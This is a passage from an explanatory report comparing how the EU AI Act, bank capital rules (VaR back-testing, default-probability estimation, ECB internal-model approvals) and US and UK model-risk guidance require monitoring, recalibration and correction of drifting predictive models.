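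Under *Article 72*, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its use. The data must allow the provider to check whether the system still complies with the Act, including the accuracy requirement. *Recital 155* lists timely correction as one purpose of this monitoring. The duty applies to every high-risk system, while FDA's draft guidance lets most US makers decide whether to have a monitoring plan.

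Article 72 does not specify a metric, a monitoring frequency or a level of deterioration that requires action. A provider that declared only AUROC could monitor only AUROC and argue that it had checked what it promised. A provider that declared an O:E ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 would have to explain a ratio of 0.70. The Act therefore gives a cautious company a reason to disclose less about calibration, because each disclosure adds to what it has to monitor.

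The provider may also not know what happened to each patient or borrower. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 contains no general duty to send the provider these outcomes. The system's logs record its operation but not the outcomes. Deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A lender that deleted them after six months could not compare a one-year default prediction with the result, so six months can hardly be "appropriate" for such a model.

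Article 73 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*) requires providers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning about them, or within 10 days for a death. Serious incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A credit model that overstated women's risk could qualify if it led a lender to break equality law, but one that overstated everyone's risk probably would not. Unlike EU medical device law, the Act does not require reports of trends in less serious incidents.

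### Correcting a system

Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies with the Act to immediately bring it back into compliance, disable it, withdraw it or recall it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring recalibration, but drift triggers the duty only if it makes the system non-compliant. If accuracy has fallen but is still "appropriate", the provider might correct the figure in the instructions and leave the model as it is.

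Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a sepsis model that learned automatically from hospital records could lower the scores of patients who stayed well only because its alerts led doctors to treat them. The rule addresses this feedback loop, but it does not clearly cover the same mistake when a team retrains a model by hand once a year.

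A correction may require a new assessment if it is a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change made after the system enters the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

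Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It expressly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so an engineer's yearly recalibration does not obviously qualify for this exemption. Recalibration can still avoid a new assessment, because Article 3's definition of a substantial modification excludes any change planned in the initial assessment, whether software or a person carries it out. A provider can therefore plan recalibration for a fixed model, much as a US maker can with a predetermined change control plan.

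An unplanned recalibration is harder to classify. Suppose a provider declares 84% sensitivity at a 15% risk threshold in the instructions, then lowers every probability to match recent outcomes. Sensitivity at that threshold falls to 75%. The probabilities are now more accurate, but the declared sensitivity is wrong. An authority could reasonably say that this affects compliance, and the provider could reasonably reply that new instructions are enough.

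CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes several borderline cases of substantial modification in recruitment software. An employer might retrain a model on the past year's applications, or use a vendor-supplied menu to lower the cut-off for a shortlist. Lowering the cut-off alters no code but can change who gets an interview. CERRE also points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, since a wider plan exempts more changes. The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE published its report in June 2026.

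The burden of a new assessment depends on the type of system. Providers of recruitment and credit-scoring systems assess themselves, so they repeat their own checks and paperwork. No outside body reviews whether a plan to "recalibrate as needed" is too broad before it takes effect. Most medical AI must be assessed by an outside organization called a notified body, which makes a new assessment slower but an overly broad plan easier to catch.

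A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. A hospital that recalibrates a model itself could therefore take on the provider's duties. Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give the new provider the documentation it needs, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing.

### When a planned correction disturbs another system

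Even a good recalibration can cause problems for other systems that use the model's output. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates a patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients under a declared plan. CERRE considers this unlikely to be a substantial modification, but the other two systems now receive scores unlike those their providers used to validate them.

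Suppose the ward system treats patients with a risk of 15% or more as high-risk, and the recalibration lowers a patient's risk from 20% to 14%. The ward system will then call a nurse only after a larger change in that patient's heart rate. The 14% may be the better estimate, but the ward system's provider tuned the alarms to the old scores.

Article 72 requires monitoring to include interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", and this interaction is clearly relevant. But the first provider may not know that the ward system exists, and the ward system's provider may not know about the update. The hospital knows about both. To remedy this, the instructions could require notice to the hospital before any recalibration, and the hospital could test the connected systems before accepting it.

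### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It is binding law, and it sets these dates:

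| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules on where product law can replace some of the Act's duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
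| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Providers must still write a monitoring plan, but they have more freedom over its contents. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. Legislators used the Omnibus to replace this with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisations. The change removed the most obvious place for a binding rule on how often to compare predictions with outcomes. The guidance, due three months before the duties begin for listed uses, could still recommend how often to do so.

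The new dates leave some doubt about whether the monitoring duties apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the classification rules and the duties in Articles 8 to 27, but not the monitoring and incident reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists both as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in products such as medical devices. That reading is possible, but it is hard to see how it could work, because the rule that makes a device high-risk does not apply yet, and neither do the accuracy requirements that the provider would have to monitor. Either way, device makers already have to monitor their products under device law.

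A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. The provider can keep selling the same model, so a company that sold a credit model in 2026 could sell an identical one in 2029 without meeting Article 15. If the model drifted, retraining it might trigger all the Act's duties, while leaving it uncorrected would not. Changing only the intercept may be too minor to count as a significant change, but the Act sets no clear limit.

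### Medical devices under two laws

Legislators removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, and left those duties to machinery law. They did not do the same for medical devices, so a maker of high-risk medical AI will have to comply with both the Act and device law.

The maker will go through a single assessment under device law that includes the Act's requirements. Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already assess devices may also check those requirements, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The maker can also add the Act's monitoring duties to its existing surveillance plan. Under Article 73, it reports only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries and deaths.

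The Commission may limit some of the Act's duties where device law gives equal or better protection. These include the accuracy and disclosure duties, but not Article 72. The accuracy requirement in device law may not cover purely prognostic tools, so these tools might have no specific accuracy requirement if the Commission dropped Article 15 for all medical software.

A planned recalibration may need no new assessment under the Act, but the maker may still need approval from its notified body under device law. Some emergency triage software is both a medical device and a listed use. The Omnibus directs makers of such software to the device procedure but does not specify which of the two starting dates applies.

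### Credit scoring and bank supervision

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so a model that scores only companies falls outside this category. The category also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer, and must write instructions for its own loan officers. If the bank buys scores from another company, that company is the provider.

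The Act relies on banking law for much of its administration. A bank can use its existing governance as most of its quality-management system and build the Act's post-market monitoring into it. A bank that only uses a credit model meets its duty to monitor the model's operation by following the governance rules in financial law. The national financial supervisor will normally enforce the Act for these systems. The Omnibus keeps them under that supervisor even if a bank builds them on its own general-purpose model, although the Commission's AI Office supervises many other systems built this way.

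A bank that provides a credit model must still comply with Articles 13, 14 and 15, which require it to declare the model's accuracy and help staff interpret the scores. But those articles do not specify the metrics, so banking law may determine in practice whether anyone compares predicted defaults with actual ones. A bank may also use the same default model to approve loans and to calculate how much capital it must hold. The Act's high-risk duties cover the loan decisions, but according to Recital 58, systems for calculating capital requirements are not high-risk. For that use, only banking law determines how closely the predicted probabilities must match actual default rates.

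## How do bank capital rules penalise miscalibrated models?

Bank capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and the law requires more of it when a bank takes more risk. With a supervisor's permission, a large bank may measure that risk with its own models. A model that understates risk therefore saves the bank money, at least until the error is found. Capital rules counter this by requiring banks to compare forecasts with outcomes, and they raise the capital requirement if trading losses exceed the model's forecasts too often.

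The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards. They bind a bank only once its country or the EU has put them into law.

### Counting bad trading days

A bank that reports a one-day 99% value-at-risk (VaR) of $10 million predicts that it will lose more than $10 million on only 1% of trading days. Anyone can check this forecast against the bank's actual losses, as they would check a stated probability. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, losses should exceed the forecast about 2.5 times. Supervisors call each such day an exception and the comparison back-testing.

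Trading suits this kind of test because the outcome is known the next day. Banks can also remove the effect of their own reactions. Under an EU regulation on EUR-Lex, they count exceptions on both the actual and the hypothetical change in a portfolio's value. The hypothetical figure assumes that the bank kept the previous day's positions, so a forecast error still shows even if traders sold as prices fell. Hospitals have no equivalent way to remove the effect of treatment from a patient's outcome.

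The number of exceptions determines the multiplier that the bank applies to its VaR when it calculates its capital requirement. The Basel Committee sorts the counts into green, amber and red zones (amber is called yellow in older texts). The last two columns of the table give the chance of each count for a correct model and for a poor one whose losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days. These chances hold if exceptions occur independently.

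| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Current US multiplier | Newer Basel multiplier | Chance for a correct model | Chance for the poor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Amber | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
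| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | Under 0.1% | 3.0% |

A correct model has about an 11% chance of an amber or red result. A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate has a 44% chance of staying green, and one at three times the rate has a 13% chance. The Basel Committee accepts that an accurate model can produce an amber result, although an inaccurate one is more likely to. A red result is much clearer evidence of a faulty model, since a correct model would produce one only about once in 4,000 years of trading.

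### What an exception costs

The Federal Reserve (2021) explains that the starting multiplier of 3 leaves a buffer for losses that the VaR model may not capture. US banks apply the multiplier both to their ordinary VaR and to a "stressed" VaR, calculated from a period of market turmoil. If the two average $50 million and $100 million, a bank with four exceptions needs $450 million of capital for these two items. A fifth exception adds $60 million, far more than any other, and raises the requirement to $510 million. A tenth brings it to $600 million.

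Under the Federal Reserve's rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), a bank uses the new multiplier until it has its next quarterly results, unless the Board tells it otherwise. Each exception stays in the count for 250 days, so a bad month can raise the bank's capital requirement for about a year.

The multiplier makes the bank hold more capital, but the bank could still keep reporting a VaR that is too low. The newer Basel standard adds a stronger sanction. If a trading desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the supervisors' standard formula instead of its own model.

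The US multipliers are binding law, but they may soon change. In March 2026 three federal agencies proposed new capital rules and withdrew a 2023 plan (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote on the final rules by the end of the year, according to a 1 December report (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

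The EU still uses the same scale as the United States. Its regulation adds between 0 and 1 to a minimum multiplier of 3, as does the version the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU (*Regulatory back testing and multiplication factors*). The EU has also legislated for the newer Basel approach, which replaces VaR in the capital calculation with the average loss on the worst days but keeps VaR for back-testing. The European Commission has delayed that change more than once, and in June 2025 postponed it to 1 January 2027. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, therefore covers both sets of rules in its guidance, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB revises guide to internal models* (2025) notes.

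### Default probabilities

Loans are harder to test than trades because defaults are rare and take a year or more to appear. Under the internal-ratings approach, a bank sorts borrowers into grades and estimates each grade's probability of default within a year. It then enters that probability into a formula set by law. For home loans in the EU, the capital required per euro lent is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

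PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults. R, set at 0.15 for home loans, represents how strongly borrowers' finances move together. N is the normal distribution function and G is its inverse. The first term in the square brackets is the default rate in a year so bad that it should occur once in 1,000. The formula subtracts PD because banks are supposed to cover expected losses separately.

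If 1,000 borrowers each owe a bank €200,000, with a PD of 2% and an LGD of 25%, 17.6% of them would default in the very bad year. Subtracting the expected 2% and multiplying by 25% gives a capital requirement of 3.9%, or €7.8 million. With a PD of 3%, the bank would need almost €10 million. An error of one percentage point in the stated PD therefore changes the capital requirement for this portfolio by about €2.1 million.

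EU law requires the bank to base its PD on the long-run average of yearly default rates, which differs from the recalibration described so far. Suppose 1% of borrowers defaulted in each of eight good years and 6% in each of two bad ones. The average is 2%, although the rate was not 2% in any year. A hospital model that was wrong every year would need correcting, but the capital rules use the long-run figure deliberately, because a bank that recalibrated to the latest good year would hold only €5 million in capital when the next recession arrived.

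The choice of years therefore matters. Without the two bad years, the bank in the example would conclude that its long-run default rate was 1%. iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), a consultancy's account of the ECB's guide to internal models, reports that the ECB now expects banks to assess formally whether past data represent the present portfolio and to analyse how their default rates have moved with the wider economy.

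Banks must then compare their estimates with what happens. The current US rule, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines back-testing as a comparison with actual outcomes from a period not used to develop the model. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation goes further by requiring a bank to revise its estimates upwards if realised defaults continue to exceed expected ones. Neither US device law nor the EU AI Act states a binding duty to recalibrate so directly. The regulation does not, however, oblige a bank to lower estimates that prove too high.

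### Thirty defaults instead of twenty

The 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 2% should produce 20 defaults in an average year. Suppose 30 default in one year. If defaults were independent of each other, chance alone would produce 30 or more in only about 2% of years. A simple binomial test would reject the model.

But borrowers do not default independently. When unemployment rises or house prices fall, many default at the same time. With the formula's own correlation of 0.15, a model that correctly predicts a 2% default rate would still see 30 or more defaults in about 21% of years. Even with a correlation of 0.05, it would do so in about 18%. So the result that looked like strong evidence against the model would occur roughly once every five years even if the model were correct.

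The correlation also raises the number of defaults needed to reject the model at the usual 5% level. The threshold is 29 if borrowers default independently, but more than 60, or three times the expected count, if the correlation is 0.15. A test that allows for correlation will therefore miss large errors, while one that ignores it will reject sound models in every recession.

Adding borrowers does little to show whether the model is wrong, because they all live through the same economy. The bank needs more years of data, or evidence from elsewhere. A weak economy is the more likely explanation if defaults also rose by half at other banks with similar customers, but if they rose only at this bank, its model or its lending standards are suspect. Supervisors therefore look at much more than the number of defaults when they review a PD model. Defaults don't automatically raise a capital multiplier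 the way trading exceptions do.

### Turning uncertainty into capital

EU rules automatically penalise uncertainty in a bank's estimate of probability of default (PD) by requiring the bank to add a margin of conservatism related to the expected range of estimation error. The margin must cover ordinary statistical error, known faults in the data or method, and changes, such as looser lending standards, that make the past a poorer guide.

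The law does not prescribe a formula for the margin, so suppose the bank adds one standard error. Its ten yearly default rates average 2%, with a standard error of about 0.67 percentage points if the years are independent. The PD it uses for capital becomes 2.67%, and the requirement rises from €7.8 million to €9.3 million. With 20 years of data in the same pattern, the standard error would fall to 0.46 points and the requirement to about €8.9 million, roughly €400,000 less than with ten years of data.

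According to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), another consultancy's summary of ECB guidance, data from outside the bank also often require a margin because they add uncertainty, and a change in the definition of default may require one too.

A European bank has to hold capital against uncertainty in its models' performance, whereas FDA, in its draft, asks device makers only to disclose such uncertainty.

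The margin also makes the PD used for capital deliberately higher than the bank's best estimate of 2%. At 2.67%, the bank would expect about 27 defaults, so 30 would look almost normal. A validator should therefore compare defaults with the best estimate to test the model's calibration, and with the higher figure to check whether the bank holds enough capital. A loan officer who used the higher figure as the borrower's true risk would overstate that risk by a third.

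### Which changes need permission

A European bank that recalibrates a credit model used for capital must decide whether the change is material. Material changes need the supervisor's approval, and others need only notification. Under the EU's 2014 standard, a change is material if, among other tests, it cuts risk-weighted assets for the affected loans by at least 15%. (Risk-weighted assets are the total to which capital ratios apply.) The bank must give two months' notice of some smaller changes and can report the rest afterwards.

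Lowering the example portfolio's PD from 3% to 2% would be a material change because it would cut the capital requirement by more than 21%. Raising the PD from 2% to 3% would not meet the numerical thresholds, which apply only to reductions. The rules therefore make it easier to correct a model that understates risk than one that overstates it.

In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed EU banking rules, released a revised standard that relies more on numerical thresholds and would substantially reduce the number of material changes. The EBA's standards become binding once the European Commission adopts them.

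Approval has also become faster. Banks used to run old and new credit models side by side while they waited for a decision. Since 1 October 2026, according to the ECB (2026), a bank can introduce a material change shortly after submitting a complete application. The bank's own control function must first credibly confirm that the new model complies with the law. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still make the bank wait for an on-site investigation.

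The faster route sets a floor on the bank's risk weights of 98% of their current level until the ECB has investigated the new model on site. In the example, lowering the PD from 3% to 2% would eventually reduce the capital requirement from almost €10 million to €7.8 million, but at first the bank would have to hold about €9.8 million. If the bank extends an approved model to new loans, the floor is 100%. The bank can use a corrected probability to manage its lending right away, but it has to wait for nearly all of the capital saving.

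That separation would be useful in medicine too, but it works in banking only because the probability and the capital benefit are separate. Recalibrating a hospital's sepsis score changes patients' treatment at once, and no regulator can hold back 98% of the effect.

The ECB conducted 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, more than 90% of them after banks requested a first approval or a material change. It now wants to focus on models that look unusual compared with those of other banks, or that may fail when the economy changes. This will shift investigators' time from models that banks want to change to ones they may prefer to leave alone.

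US rules rely more on notification. A bank needs approval before it first uses internal models to calculate its capital requirements, but a later change that materially alters its risk-weighted assets generally requires only notification to its supervisor.

### Machine learning

In July 2025, the ECB (2025) published a revised guide, its first to set out detailed expectations for machine learning in capital models. A bank may use such techniques if it can explain the model's results and if better performance justifies the added complexity. The ECB updated the guide in June 2026, but Management Solutions found the expectations on machine learning unchanged.

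The guide is not binding, and in June 2026 the ECB (2026) stressed that its supervisory publications create no new legal obligations. But the ECB also decides whether a bank may use a model, so a bank that ignores the guide should expect close questioning.

According to iason, the ECB expects banks to treat a move from a mainly traditional model to a mainly machine-learning one as a material change. Validators should test the new model on borrowers and periods not used to train it. They should also check whether its results depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training, and may need to do so more often than for a simpler model. When estimates differ from actual defaults, the bank should be able to find out why.

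The ECB is strictest about "dynamic" models, which recalibrate or otherwise change themselves as new data arrive. A bank has to justify using one and monitor how it evolves. Its procedures should prevent the model from automatically making any material change, or any smaller change that requires advance notice. They should also detect when a series of small updates adds up to a material change. Five successive updates that each cut risk-weighted assets by 4%, well below the 15% threshold, would together cut them by more than 18%.

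A significant change in the ranking or distribution of loans should also count as material. This catches some updates that a capital threshold would miss. A retrained model might leave the average probability of default at 2% but move thousands of borrowers between grades, which would affect who gets a loan and at what price. Even an intercept update can change the distribution if it pushes many borrowers into a riskier grade.

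The ECB's approach to dynamic models is much less permissive than the FDA's change plans, because a material change needs an application even if it was planned. Banks can still recalibrate models automatically, as long as the changes are minor and they keep track of the total change.

### Weak tests and mixed incentives

Only about 2.5 exceptions are expected a year, so back-testing provides little evidence about a model's accuracy. A longer window would help. Over 1,000 days, flagging any model with 15 or more exceptions would wrongly flag a correct model about 8% of the time and miss the poor model, with its 2% exception rate, about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and the bank may have changed both its model and its portfolio by then. A loss just above VaR also counts the same as one five times as large.

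The Basel Committee conceded the "imperfect nature of the signal" when it designed the system, but still regarded back-testing as the best available incentive for banks to improve their models. That is a reasonable defence of the graduated scale, which imposes only a small penalty when the evidence is weak, but it does not show that the increases are large enough.

The penalties may not be large enough to remove the benefit of understating risk. If trading losses follow a normal distribution, the poor model understates VaR by about 12%. Its multiplier, averaged over all possible exception counts, would be about 3.32, compared with 3.05 for a correct model. The higher multiplier offsets most of the understatement, but the bank would still hold about 4% less capital than with the correct model unless the supervisor took further action. The saving would be larger with real trading losses, which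 include more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, may also require extra capital if a bank's calculated requirement does not match its market risk. An incentive that depends on supervisory judgement is harder for a bank to predict or exploit.

Some banks may instead overstate VaR to avoid exceptions, although the multiplier gives them little reason to. A model that overstated VaR by 11% would almost never leave the green zone, but it would still raise capital by about 9%. Banks might accept the extra capital to avoid awkward questions from supervisors or, under the newer standard, to keep permission for a trading desk's model. An overcautious bank is safer, but its managers learn less from its VaR about which risks are growing.

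For loans, the greater danger is that a bank will choose a lenient model. Credit models can differ as the ovarian cancer models did, and a bank with several defensible models has a reason to prefer the one that requires the least capital. Between 2016 and 2021, the ECB reviewed banks' internal models, partly to reduce unwarranted differences in their risk-weighted assets. The ECB says the review substantially improved compliance.

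Legislators have also limited how far a lenient model can lower a bank's capital requirement. By 2030, an EU bank's total risk-weighted assets will generally have to reach at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. Large US banks must calculate their capital requirements using both their own models and the standard formulas, then meet the stricter one. These floors protect against bad models, but they also reduce the reward for accuracy, because a more accurate PD may not change a bank's requirement once a floor determines it.

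Some portfolios have too few defaults for any of these checks to work. If a bank lends to 100 large companies and gives each a PD of 0.1%, it would expect one default over ten years. If none occurs, the record is still consistent with a true rate of about 0.3%, three times the bank's estimate. The ECB encourages banks to use the standard formulas for small portfolios or those with little representative data, which is sensible when a bank's own estimates can't be checked.

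### Relief in a crisis

Exceptions tend to come in clusters, because a VaR model built on data from calm markets cannot adjust immediately to a crash. When markets fell in March 2020, banks recorded several exceptions within weeks. Applying the multipliers strictly would have raised capital requirements at many banks at once, and could have pushed them to sell assets into a falling market.

The EU therefore let supervisors exclude individual banks' exceptions from 2020 and 2021 if those exceptions did not result from faults in the model. The US rule already allowed the Federal Reserve to choose a different adjustment for a particular bank.

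The case for relief is strongest when the exceptions result from a shock that no reasonable model could have forecast, since a higher multiplier would then penalise the bank for bad luck. It is hard to tell whether exceptions come from such a shock or from a model that reacts too slowly. Three exceptions in the first week of a crash may be bad luck, but if exceptions are still occurring a month later, the model has had ample time to raise its forecasts. The EU's condition allows supervisors to make this distinction, but to do so they need the dates and sizes of the losses and a record of how quickly the bank's VaR rose, as well as the number of exceptions.

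## What does model-risk guidance ask banks to monitor and correct?

Capital rules cover only the models a bank uses to calculate its capital. Banks also use models to approve loans, set prices, value assets and detect money laundering, and some banks have hundreds. Supervisors address all of these through guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. The guidance covers a model from design to retirement, but it has much less legal force than the capital rules. In April 2026, US regulators stated that their guidance was unenforceable.

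### The US guidance of 2011

For 15 years the main US text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued and bankers call SR 11-7. The third main federal bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition covered credit scores and arguably many spreadsheets. It also covered methods based on expert opinion if they produced a number.

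The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can find a model's faults and get them corrected. The regulators did not expect a model's users to do this reliably, because people seldom question a result that benefits them. For example, a sales team paid by the number of loans it makes has little reason to complain that default probabilities are too low. Banks were therefore generally expected to assign validation to people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it was judged valid.

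Validators first examined whether the model's design, assumptions and data made sense. Once the model was in use, the bank had to monitor whether changes in its customers, products or markets had made the model less suitable. It also had to track how often staff overruled the model. If they overruled it frequently, or if their decisions turned out better than the model's, the model probably needed revision. The regulators also told banks to review every model at least once a year.

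The third element was outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's outputs with what later happened. The regulators recommended using several tests, because some measure how well a model ranks cases and others how accurate its forecasts are. A bank that followed this advice would probably check calibration as well as discrimination. For forecasts that take years to verify, banks were to add early-warning measures, such as missed payments in the first few months of a loan. If results consistently fell outside the bank's limits, the bank was to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model, and someone independent was to review any recalibration.

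The 2011 guidance also suggested that banks could quantify a model's uncertainty with a confidence interval, and report a range to avoid "spurious precision". For example, a report to managers might forecast that between 2.4% and 3.6% of borrowers will default, instead of giving only the central figure of 3%. Banks could also make their estimates deliberately cautious, but the regulators warned that this did not excuse them from improving a poor model. Too much caution can also lead staff to discount the model's outputs.

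### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this text with a shorter one. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2 and kept the old title, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and in the same bulletin withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The new definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical or economic theory. The guidance also excludes generative AI, for which the OCC (2026) has since given examiners a separate framework. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

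A bank now decides how much attention to give a model based on the model's exposure (how much business depends on it) and purpose. For a model it considers immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more important.

The same three kinds of check remain:

- **Conceptual soundness:** Validators assess the model's design, assumptions, data and early tests. If a model's theory is hard to examine, as with some machine learning, they may instead use tools that help to interpret it, or compare it with other models.
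- **Outcomes analysis:** The bank compares outputs with real outcomes. If it finds material errors, or if deviations persistently exceed its own thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** The bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when its products, exposures, activities, clients, data or markets change. If not, the remedy may be an adjustment, redevelopment or an overlay.

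An overlay is a correction that staff apply to a model's output without changing the model. For example, if a large local employer announces it will close, a bank might raise the default probabilities of borrowers in that town by a third before any of them misses a payment. Overlays are quick and can reflect information that is not yet in the data. They also depend heavily on judgement, so a bank can misuse them to get the result it wants.

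The biggest change is that the agencies' wording is less firm. In 2011 they wrote that recalibration "is warranted" when outcomes consistently fall outside the bank's limits, but in 2026 they wrote that it "may be warranted". The word "should" appears on almost every page of the old guidance but only once in the new guidance, in a footnote about generative AI. Elsewhere in the new guidance, the agencies describe "sound practice" or what banks "generally" do.

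They also dropped the annual review, the independent review of recalibrations, and the advice on ranges and confidence intervals. Their only remaining guidance on communicating uncertainty is a general remark that people who use a model's output benefit from understanding and communicating its limitations.

### What the bank decides for itself

The bank chooses the metrics, the thresholds and the frequency of checks, so banks can respond differently to the same error without clearly departing from the 2026 guidance. Suppose three banks use the same credit model, which predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, and 3.9% do, giving an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.3. The first bank has set its limit for this ratio at 1.2, so it investigates and recalibrates. The second has set its limit at 1.5 and does nothing. The third tracks only AUROC, which has not changed, so it does not notice the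 problem.

Banks made most of these choices under the 2011 guidance too, so the loss of the annual review may matter more than the softer wording. A yearly review did not guarantee a good test, but it gave someone a regular chance to ask why the bank had chosen AUROC. However, a fixed schedule can waste effort on models that have not drifted. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

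### Models bought from vendors

Many banks buy credit scores and other models from vendors that keep the code and training data secret. In 2011 the regulators told banks to obtain evidence and test results from these vendors, and to expect them to monitor their products and share the findings. They also told banks to check each model against their own outcomes and to plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it.

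The 2026 text is less demanding. The agencies accept that a bank may never see a vendor's code, data or method, and they no longer mention contingency plans. They still call it sound practice for the bank to understand the product's design and performance, monitor the product, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank can use the results to justify an overlay even if it cannot change the model.

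Unlike most makers of medical AI, a bank has its own data on outcomes, so it can test a vendor's model without the vendor's help, even if the model's workings are secret. Finding out why the model went wrong will usually be harder.

### What happens to a bank that ignores the guidance

The agencies say that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot criticise a bank merely for failing to compare predicted defaults with actual ones. But if that failure leads the bank to underprice so many loans that it endangers its finances, its supervisor can intervene.

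The line between the two cases is unclear, which may delay intervention. A missing test is easy to spot and correct in the first year, but by the time the resulting losses look unsafe, the bank may have used the model for several years. This risk is lower for models that a bank uses to calculate its capital, because binding rules still require the bank to validate them.

The FDIC's *Model Risk Management Core Analysis Procedures* (2025), which cite the earlier 2011 guidance, tell examiners to consider whether a bank's policies set accuracy thresholds and specify what must happen if performance deteriorates. Examiners also look for large overlays and for models that failed validation but are still in use. The FDIC told them not to criticise a bank with simple, low-risk models for omitting some of these practices.

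In *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell welcomes the new flexibility. It expects lower compliance costs and thinks a bank with a sound reason can now depart from the guidance more confidently. The firm notes that the 2011 text was never formally binding either, but its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it. The firm also advises banks that depend heavily on vendors to think carefully before abandoning contingency plans.

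The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The complaint was about supervisory criticism in general, but the same reasoning applies to model-risk guidance that rules out criticism in advance.

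Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools to check that banks' AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules. That may be true at banks whose managers already take validation seriously. The argument is less reassuring when a bank wants to cut its validation team, because under the guidance that team can no longer warn of criticism from supervisors.

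### Britain and Canada

The Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor, is more specific about what should follow a breach. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks and other firms with permission to use internal models for capital, and covers all their models, including those not used for capital.

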